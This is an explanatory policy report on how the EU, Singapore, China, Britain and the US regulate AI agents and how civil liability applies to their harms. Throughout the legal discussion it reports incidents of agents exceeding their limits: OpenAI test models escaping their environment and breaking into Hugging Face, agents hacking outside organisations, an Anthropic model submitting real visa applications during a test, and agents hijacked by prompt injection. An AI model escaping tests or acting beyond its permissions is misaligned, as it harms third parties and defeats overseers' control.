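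Nannini and colleagues reply to earlier versions of this criticism. In their view, the Act already covers agents in principle because legislators deliberately regulated what systems do rather than how engineers build them. They say critics have overlooked the draft standards, the wider system of product-safety law and the many other EU laws that apply to particular actions. They advise providers to start with a full list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and then work out which laws each one triggers.

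Gardhouse and colleagues mainly advise lawmakers, while Nannini and colleagues explain to companies how to comply with the current law. Both groups accept that classification depends on use, that the standards are unfinished and that official guidance on agents is thin. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, before the draft guidelines, but guidance has remained thin. In November, the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to work on agents or AI companions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

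Nannini and colleagues disagree more deeply with Gardhouse and colleagues about what it means when an agent cannot comply. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. Suppose the recruitment agent remembers past decisions and gradually begins to favour certain applicants, and the vendor can't tell when or why. In Nannini and colleagues' view, the requirements are working as intended, because nobody should sell such an agent for recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues would see the same case as a sign that a law designed for stable products is poorly suited to a technology that adapts as it works.

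Nannini and colleagues have the better argument here. Job applicants deserve protection from untraceable bias, and the difficulty of providing it is a poor reason to relax the rule.

Their case is weaker for agents that are not high-risk. In their table, a coding agent is subject to transparency duties and, if its code goes into digital products, to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Neither necessarily limits what the agent can delete from a company's live systems. Other laws may apply if the company runs essential services, but they depend on the company's sector, not on the agent's permissions. For these agents, Gardhouse and colleagues are right that greater danger does not lead to stricter duties.

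For high-risk agents, the main problem is that suitable rules are not applied, though some, like the accuracy requirement, also fit poorly. For powerful agents outside the listed uses, the problem is that the Act's test of intended purpose fits them poorly.

### New dates and late standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. The EU Council gave this package of amendments its final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Many web pages still give the August date.

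| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and safety components under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | In effect |

The length of the tasks agents can complete would grow about 22-fold during the 16 months added to the Annex III deadline if METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months held (2^(16/3.6) ≈ 22).

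The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them through a joint committee. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. By early 2026, only the standard on quality management had completed its public consultation. The risk management standard alone had more than 400 requests for reconsideration under review. The committee aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

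It is uncertain how well the standards will deal with agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy, but that recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the cybersecurity draft. Most of the committee's members come from industry, and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. If the process fails, the Commission can write binding specifications itself.

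### Enforcement powers and staffing

National authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If the same company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises both. The ordering agent's vendor and model developer are separate companies, so a national authority would supervise the vendor and the AI Office would supervise the model developer. An investigator would have to combine information from both to determine whether the model or the vendor's software had caused a failure.

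The authorities have strong powers on paper. They can demand documents, evaluate systems, order corrections, impose fines and take products off the market. National authorities can also inspect premises without warning. People harmed by an AI system can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue, so they have to rely on other laws such as the Product Liability Directive.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

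In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers such tests.

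By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers report about their own models.

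That would take expertise the AI Office may not have. In late 2025 it had 125 staff across six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice recommended 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the safety unit. METR employs about 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks.

Low pay makes it hard for the AI Office to hire. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its senior technical staff earn a base salary of about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 at leading AI companies' European offices. It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power to test the largest models itself, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

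National authorities are competing for the same specialists. Germany's September 2025 draft plan provided for 100 full-time posts, but those staff would also have to run a supervised testing programme for companies and a help desk.

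## Rules and guidance written for agents in Asia, Britain and the United States

The EU regulates agents through a general law on AI systems. Singapore and China have issued documents specifically about agents, and US Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill about them, the AI AGENT Act. Britain mostly applies its existing data protection and consumer law to agents.

| Instrument | Who has to act | Is it binding? | Who enforces it? | Main gap it addresses |
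|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Nobody | How a company should limit and supervise its own agents |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Government agencies first, then developers and platforms | No, but binding rules may follow | Internet and sector regulators, once there are rules | Which decisions an agent may take alone |
| British data protection law | Organisations whose agents handle personal data | Yes, though the guidance on agents is not | Information Commissioner's Office | How much personal data an agent may use |
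| British consumer law | Businesses whose agents deal with consumers | Yes | Mainly the Competition and Markets Authority | Agents that mislead customers |
| AI AGENT Act | Agent providers and large online platforms | Only if it becomes law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Agents that work against their own users |

### Eleven texts, several kinds of agent

A rule about agents has to say what an agent is. The eleven texts that Osmond and Jego surveyed in March 2026 disagree on basic points:

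- The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents.
- New Zealand's guidance for businesses requires only one system, which performs tasks for a user by "designing its workflow and using available tools".
- The Australian state of New South Wales adds that an agent learns continuously.
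- The EU AI Act, the OECD and NIST have no separate definition and treat agents as AI systems with some degree of autonomy.
- The G7 group of large economies focuses on "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems".

Osmond and Jego argue that a poor definition places duties on people who do not control the risk. The G7's wording points to the companies that train the largest models. But a small, old model can do serious damage if somebody runs it in a loop and lets it change a live database, and the person who grants that access controls the risk. A law that assumes agents learn continuously might also make companies recertify a system that has not changed, because in most agents the model stays fixed and the software feeds it stored notes.

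The ordering agent is one model with email and payment tools, so it meets New Zealand's definition, but it is not agentic AI under the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition. The parts company could make the system safer by having one agent read suppliers' emails, another place orders without seeing those emails, and a third coordinate the two. The Supervisor's definition would then cover it. A law based on that definition would therefore impose extra duties on the safer design but not on the riskier one.

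The Supervisor was describing a technology, not drafting a law, so nobody faces that result today. Even a better definition would solve only part of the problem. New Zealand's definition covers the ordering agent, but a law would need a separate clause to settle whether the vendor or the parts company should have capped the night's spending.

The definition Osmond and Jego propose has weaknesses too. They criticise official texts for describing software as if it could reason and decide, yet they define an agent as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". They also describe it as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails", which, read literally, would exclude the OpenAI models that left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

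### Singapore's advice to deployers

The survey covers Singapore's 2020 AI framework, which does not define agents. By the time of the survey, Singapore had launched a separate framework for agents, on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is responsible for the agent framework, revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

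IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents loosely instead of strictly defining them. More usefully, it separates an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). This answers much of Osmond and Jego's criticism, because a deployer sets the permissions and an auditor can check them.

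IMDA asks deployers to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and prepare its users. It prefers limits enforced by software over written instructions the model might ignore. It also says nobody should give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Amazon's Kiro would have met that rule, since employees said it had the same permissions as the engineers using it. IMDA's advice to grant only the access a task requires would have done more to prevent the outage.

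IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, and recommends blocking an action by default when the software cannot reach a supervisor. Together, these recommendations would have held all 40 of the parts company's orders until morning. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, but this would have repeated the company's mistake, because every order was below the limit.

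One of the framework's case studies describes a better control. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the company sets a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond the agent's authority. In another case study, the software company Dayos sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it:

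- The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample.
- For about 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new releases to live systems.

IMDA also wants companies to check the people who approve agents' actions by measuring how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is a reason to investigate a reviewer but does not prove carelessness.

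Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A buyer can make some of the advice binding by putting it in a contract. For example, the parts company could require its vendor to log every tool call and supply access keys with narrow permissions. IMDA recommends requesting both.

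A contract does not cover private individuals who run agents for themselves. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, includes not leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods. That advice could have helped MJ Rathbun's owner, but the owner had no duty to follow it.

### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued a policy document called the Implementation Opinions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the document's definition of agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, make decisions, interact and act on their own. The document is as much about industrial growth as about safety. Ten of its 38 numbered items deal with security and governance, while 19 promote uses of agents in fields from farming to the courts.

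The Opinions divide decisions into those only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those it may take by itself. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them. The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in each group, so a provider cannot yet tell from them whether an agent may make a payment by itself.

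Even a clear answer might not have helped the parts company, because it had authorised orders of up to €5,000 and its agent placed 40 orders within that limit. The right to a final say is useful only if the company learns of the orders before the money is spent.

The agencies plan to regulate sensitive sectors more strictly. Regulators would decide which uses to permit in those sectors and could require registration, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the agencies would rely mostly on companies' own assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The ordering agent would probably receive this lighter treatment.

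Neither China's document nor Singapore's has the force of law, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026). Many items in China's document are instructions to officials to study or develop measures, such as mandatory standards for agents in healthcare and transport. Officials are also to explore a registration platform that would record agents' identities, abilities and developers. Such a register could help people in Shambaugh's position, but only if the owners of agents like MJ Rathbun had to use it.

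Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents overstated, because people can impose hard limits on computing power, credit and access. A hard limit on credit would have capped the ordering agent's loss. The argument is weaker for highly capable models, since OpenAI's models got past the limits of their test environment.

### Britain's use of general law

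Britain has mostly chosen to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this policy through successive governments that preferred light regulation. Under this policy, a regulator can act against a company without first deciding whether its software is an agent.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, accepts that agentic AI has no legal definition. Osmond and Jego report that the ICO, in its early guidance, warns against giving agents overly broad purposes or more personal data than they need, and expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions. The guidance is not binding, but the ICO can fine organisations for breaking the underlying law. The parts company, for example, should give its agent access to the purchasing inbox and not to everyone's email, but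 data protection law would not limit what the agent spends.

Osmond and Jego object that an agent cannot broaden its own purpose, because its developer decides what it can access. But in data protection law, the purpose is the organisation's reason for using the data. The ICO's warning therefore applies to the people Osmond and Jego want to hold responsible.

Data protection law also gives third parties enforceable rights, which the Singaporean and Chinese documents do not. A supplier's employee whose details appear in an email has rights over that data even without a contract with the parts company or its vendor.

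Consumer law also applies to a business whether a person or an agent deals with its customers. If a shop's agent invents a deadline for a discount, the shop has misled the customer. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for this. The parts company could not rely on this protection, because it buys as a business.

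British, American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies have jointly published security guidance on agents. Its recommendations include minimal permissions, human approval for riskier actions and gradual deployment, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The guidance is voluntary, but the firm thinks it may become a practical baseline for organisations that use agents.

### The AI AGENT Act

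Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill is mainly about competition and consumer protection. It would give users the right to bring their own agents to large online platforms and require those agents to be loyal.

The right of access in the draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them on the same terms as if they acted themselves. The platform would have to maintain an interface for such agents and could not favour its own agents. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer, who could send an independent agent to shop there instead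 of using Amazon's Alexa.

The duty of loyalty would forbid an agent from benefiting itself at its user's expense, causing the user foreseeable harm or departing from the user's reasonable expectations. The agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records and get the user's specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. Users could not waive these protections.

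The draft would require agent providers to register with the FTC, which could remove them from the register and seek fines, with each affected user treated as a separate violation. Providers would also have to take reasonable measures to keep their agents within the rules. The draft attributes an agent's own violations to its provider when there is a pattern of them, so a single serious incident might not be attributed to a provider that had taken reasonable measures.

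The ordering agent would be outside the bill because it deals with suppliers by email. If it bought through a large marketplace instead, the duty of care would fit the case well, because a prudent buyer would be unlikely to place 40 orders with one supplier overnight on the basis of an email.

### Why access and loyalty pull in different directions

A duty of loyalty addresses the risk that an agent works as designed but for someone other than its user, which spending caps and security tests miss. An agent would break this duty if it steered its user towards sellers who paid its provider, or if it used its user's data for advertising.

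Compulsory access to platforms could make other risks worse. More agents would hold people's payment details and act on their accounts, and each would be a target for prompt injection. A dishonest seller can fool even an agent that is loyal to its user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that sellers may write their pages to influence agents, and that compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform.

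The draft's first check on providers is also weak. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply, and it would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not explicitly bar their agents from platforms in the meantime. Platforms could set security standards and refuse agents that did not meet them, but they would have to report each refusal, and the provider could appeal.

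Even so, an official interface is safer than a shared password, because the platform can withdraw the agent's access without also cutting off the user. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser, so the less safe method would remain available.

Loyalty is also hard to verify. Goodman points out that a mistaken guess about what a user wants can look much like favouring the provider. Suppose someone asks for a good hotel in New York and the agent books an expensive one that pays the agent's provider a commission. The log would show the booking but might not show whether the commission influenced it. An auditor could repeat the request many times, changing only which hotel pays a commission, and see whether the agent's choice changes too.

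The rules on access and loyalty do not protect third parties, because the agent owes its duties only to its user. An agent looking for the best deal might reserve rooms at ten hotels and cancel nine on the last day, which would serve its user but leave nine hotels with an empty room. The draft would let platforms exclude agents that repeatedly help with fraud or malicious activity, but this protects others only after repeated harm. It would also create a working group to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced does not settle who bears a loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

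### The bills in December 2026

Warner is the only sponsor of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, according to the official record (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it and does not appear to have moved since. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill of Warner's at the start of October.

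Like the Gottheimer–Lawler bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, the AI AGENT Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Warner's party, the Democrats, won both houses in November, so the bill may do better in committee if it is reintroduced. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Support for rules on agents crosses party lines to some extent. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

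### Special rules or general law

The best argument for relying on general law is that different technologies can cause the same harm. If the parts company had used a program that reorders parts by fixed rules, a false stock figure could have triggered the same 40 orders, and a law on agents would not have applied. General law also avoids disputes over definitions, and existing regulators have experience and powers.

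But general law can be patchy. Ritchie and colleagues favour updating the legal framework for AI agents. They note that the British government acknowledged in 2021 that separate regulators might take contradictory approaches or impose overlapping burdens.

The best argument for special rules for agents is that some problems arise only when people delegate to software. Website operators cannot respect an agent's authority unless there is an agreed way to prove, limit and withdraw it. A data protection or consumer regulator cannot create such a system alone. The AI AGENT Act would give the technical part of the work to NIST, which has already begun work on agent identity.

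Users also cannot easily tell whose interests an agent serves. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* therefore proposes that both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent should have a duty to act in users' best interests, especially where the stakes are high. This goes further than Warner's draft, which concentrates on the agent's provider. Extending the duty to the model's developer makes sense where the model itself could favour the developer's products, but a developer can hardly be responsible for a commission that another company arranged.

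The arguments support different rules, so a legislature can use both approaches. Duties not to mislead people or misuse their data should stay the same whether a person or software does the work. Proving and withdrawing an agent's authority needs new rules, which would work best if they depended on the powers someone gives the software, such as the power to spend money or delete data. A duty to cap a night's spending would then apply to the parts company whether it used one agent, three agents or a program with fixed rules.

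## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A cap on what an agent can spend in a night can limit a loss, and civil liability determines who bears it. An injured person can claim compensation from whoever is responsible. Someone harmed by an agent has three main routes to compensation, which courts developed for harm caused by careless people, physical goods and human employees.

| Route | Usual defendant | What the injured person must prove | Step that an agent makes hard |
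|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any deployer, agent provider or model developer that was careless | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm resulting from it | Foreseeability, and often causation |
| Product liability | The agent provider or model developer | A defect in the product, and harm resulting from the defect | Defect |
| Vicarious liability | The deployer | A wrongful act by someone working for the defendant, as part of that work | An actor the law can treat as an employee |

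### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the injured person must identify something a person or company carelessly did or failed to do, such as a vendor shipping an agent without a filter or a deployer setting no cap. A mistake by the agent does not by itself prove carelessness, because careful companies' agents make mistakes too.

US courts sometimes test for negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss the precaution would prevent. Suppose a daily cap of €20,000 would cost the parts company €500 a year in staff time, and the company has a 1% chance each year of a night like the one with the 40 orders. The cap would have cut the loss from €196,000 to €19,600, a saving of €176,400. A 1% chance of saving that amount is worth €1,764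 a year, which is more than the €500 cost, so the company was negligent under this test to go without the cap.

The formula is less useful for behaviour nobody has seen before. After its model submitted real visa applications during a test, for example, Anthropic could fairly argue that it had no way to estimate the probability beforehand. But courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the chain of events, and every published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. A vendor can no longer call prompt injection a surprise, and since July 2026 a developer would also struggle to claim that it never expected a model to escape a test.

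The injured person must also prove that the carelessness probably caused the harm. Suppose the ordering agent's vendor carelessly left out a filter that stops 40% of fraudulent emails. The claim fails because the fraud would probably have succeeded anyway. If the filter stopped 70%, the claim would succeed in full. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that courts already deal with this uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have helped the patient. Some courts compensate such patients for the lost chance of recovery. By that method, the vendor would owe 40% of €196,000, or €78,400, for leaving out the 40% filter.

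In a negligence claim, the type of loss can be a bigger obstacle than foreseeability or causation. Courts in many countries seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Agents mostly move money, send messages and edit files, so much of the harm they do is purely financial.

### Product liability

A person injured by a product can bring a product liability claim against its maker, and may not have to prove carelessness. US courts recognise defects in manufacturing (one item departs from its intended design), in design, and in warnings. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a safer, practical design was available.

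Lawyers still dispute whether software counts as a product. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states, includes a finding that rules developed for tangible goods have "produced inconsistent results" for software and AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide, the court accepted that an app could be a product. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the claim could proceed because it concerned the app's design and not the ideas the app expressed. The court did not decide whether the app was defective.

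A defect is harder to prove in an agent than in a toaster. If the ordering agent makes a serious mistake on one night in a thousand, a court has to decide whether it is defective or just imperfect in the way a human buyer would be. Published tests can help the injured person. For example, Anthropic's probes cut successful attacks on its coding agent by more than three quarters, which is evidence that a safer design exists, at least for that agent.

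Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the injured person, because US manufacturers are liable for such defects however careful they were. But someone would still have to obtain the data and connect a flaw in it to a particular bad order.

The vendor and the model developer may also blame each other. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes how agent providers depend on model providers. The maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a defect that someone else introduced when building it into a product. A model developer can therefore argue that the model was fine and the vendor connected it to the wrong tools. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a rule that would limit that argument by treating the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third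 party "substantially and unforeseeably alters it".

### Vicarious liability

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. Applying this rule to agents would give the people they harm the simplest route to compensation, because nobody would need to examine how the deployer had set the agent up. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects courts to look at the permissions, credentials and instructions that a company gave its agent, much as they look at the scope of an employee's job.

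Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents because it normally requires a wrong by an employee. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a wrong. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the same act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, proposed in 2023 that the law treat a company's algorithms much like its employees.

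Even then, the deployer would be liable only if the agent was doing the deployer's work. An employer is not usually liable when an employee assaults someone on a private outing, and the owner of MJ Rathbun could argue that the agent's job was to fix code, not to write about Scott Shambaugh. That argument would be weak, because the owner had told the agent to answer comments itself. In practice, though, Shambaugh does not know whom to sue.

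Some companies have tried to treat their software as a separate actor. After its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. It based its decision on negligence, so it did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee.

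### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has written that tribunal's answer into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that the law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and how much the injured person was to blame.

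Under the statute, a company cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent acted alone. It can still argue, using much the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The statute does not create a new claim, so the injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. Its main value is probably that a judge cannot dismiss a case just because no human chose the harmful act.

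AB 316 also does not divide liability among several defendants, so Anita Srinivasan (2026) wants legislators who extend the law to add rules for doing so. The law would not help the owner of the cold store on the industrial estate either, because no single agent was at fault there.

### Liability for the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach is a well-documented case for testing these routes. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

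In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have a fairly good case that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, so the danger was foreseeable, and they let the tests continue. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitor would have raised the alarm before the breach, which is useful evidence of causation. The records would contain much more evidence, since the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the models.

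The claim is weakest on the loss, because most of it was presumably the cost of investigating and repairing systems, which a court might treat as purely financial. Courts differ on whether copied or altered data counts as damaged property.

Product liability fits the breach poorly because OpenAI had not sold the research model that did most of the damage. Vicarious liability would fit well if courts extended it to software. If a human security tester broke into another company's systems during an exercise for OpenAI, OpenAI would probably be liable, and the agents were doing the same job. The main federal hacking law also lets victims sue, but it requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

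### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has passed legislation settling some questions that American courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Agents already in use will mostly stay under the old rules.

The directive classes software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The vendor of an agent is its manufacturer, and the developer of a defective model inside it can be liable too. An injured person can claim full compensation from either. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale while they still control the software, such as defects caused by an update or by a failure to provide one. Free and open-source software supplied outside any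 commercial activity is exempt.

The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
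- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Manufacturers will surely try this defence when agents develop unexpected behaviour.

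Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes data used for work and property used only for work. It also does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

The new rules suit agents that control physical things far better than agents that do office work. Suppose an agent that manages a building's heating turns it off during a frost to save money, and a pipe bursts. The tenant upstairs can claim for €8,000 of ruined furniture, but the company that runs the shop below cannot claim for €30,000 of spoiled stock. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive either, nor could the job applicants whom the recruitment agent wrongly rejected, unless the rejection made one of them ill.

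### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, which national laws govern. It would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals, against deployers as well as developers, and for any kind of loss that national law recognises. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

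The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and made causation easier to prove. Suppose an employer ignores an instruction to have a recruiter review every rejection, and the agent turns down a qualified applicant. The applicant would have had to prove that the employer failed to follow the instruction, that this failure had probably influenced the agent's output, and that the output caused the harm. The court would then have presumed that the failure caused the output unless the employer disproved it.

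Applicants have lost that help, but it would not have guaranteed them compensation. They would still have had to prove fault. For systems that are not high-risk, such as the ordering agent, the presumption would have applied only where a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also did not cover contractual claims, and the parts company's best claim against its vendor is probably in contract.

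The incidents of 2026 have renewed calls for legislation on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast published in October (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, had publicly pointed to gaps in protection when large companies' experiments harm people or European businesses. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

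The AI Act gives a harmed business no right to sue, so Virkkunen's answer does not address who would compensate Hugging Face. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the breach, Hugging Face would receive none of the money.

### How much of the law to change

Herbosch thinks the general principles of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, are sound. Courts have handled uncertain causes and complicated products before, though many scholars assume that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing rules. He would make targeted changes, mainly for highly complex systems and for those whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer or user. An article in Lawfare explains that imposing heavy liability too early could stop developers from improving systems that mostly benefit others. Self-driving cars, for example, may improve with use and prevent accidents years from now, but today's buyers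 won't pay for that future benefit.

Herbosch's comparison with ordinary products is convincing for an agent with a defined job, but less so for the most capable agents. He limits his article to existing and foreseeable systems, which he describes as "weak" AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. The OpenAI agents that left their test and broke into another company did considerably more than perform a specific task.

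Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants larger changes. Stanciuc reports that Weil warned existing law might hold nobody responsible for an agent's act, even one that would be a crime if a person did it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two main weaknesses in US law: the injured person must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. He proposes strict liability, so that a developer would pay even if it took reasonable care. In October 2026 he still argued that the law fell short (Weil 2026, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*).

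Liability for an AI agent is usually compared to liability for keeping a tiger. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* explains that the owner is liable if the tiger gets out and bites someone, however strong the cage was. This rule makes sense when one party chooses to create a danger that strangers cannot avoid, but less sense when a coding agent deletes its own user's files.

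A proposal described by the Institute for Law & AI would use punitive damages to address disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose an AI system causes $2 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, and a court could order the developer to pay such an amount in punitive damages even if the developer had been only ordinarily negligent. The prospect of paying it would give developers a reason to prevent the larger disaster.

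The size of the extra award depends on a probability that no court can measure. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the award would be $10 million instead of $100 million. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $100 million would be 50 times. The method also requires a smaller accident to happen first, and the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that liability has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to give such a warning.

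The Trump administration also favours lawsuits, but as an alternative to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules would. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that the prospect of having to pay for harm gives companies a reason to find and fix risks before release.

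Bessent describes something closer to strict liability than to existing law. Creators are now generally liable only if somebody proves that they were careless or that their product was defective. If the administration wants creators to pay for the harm caused by what they build, it has a reason to support at least some of the bills in Congress.

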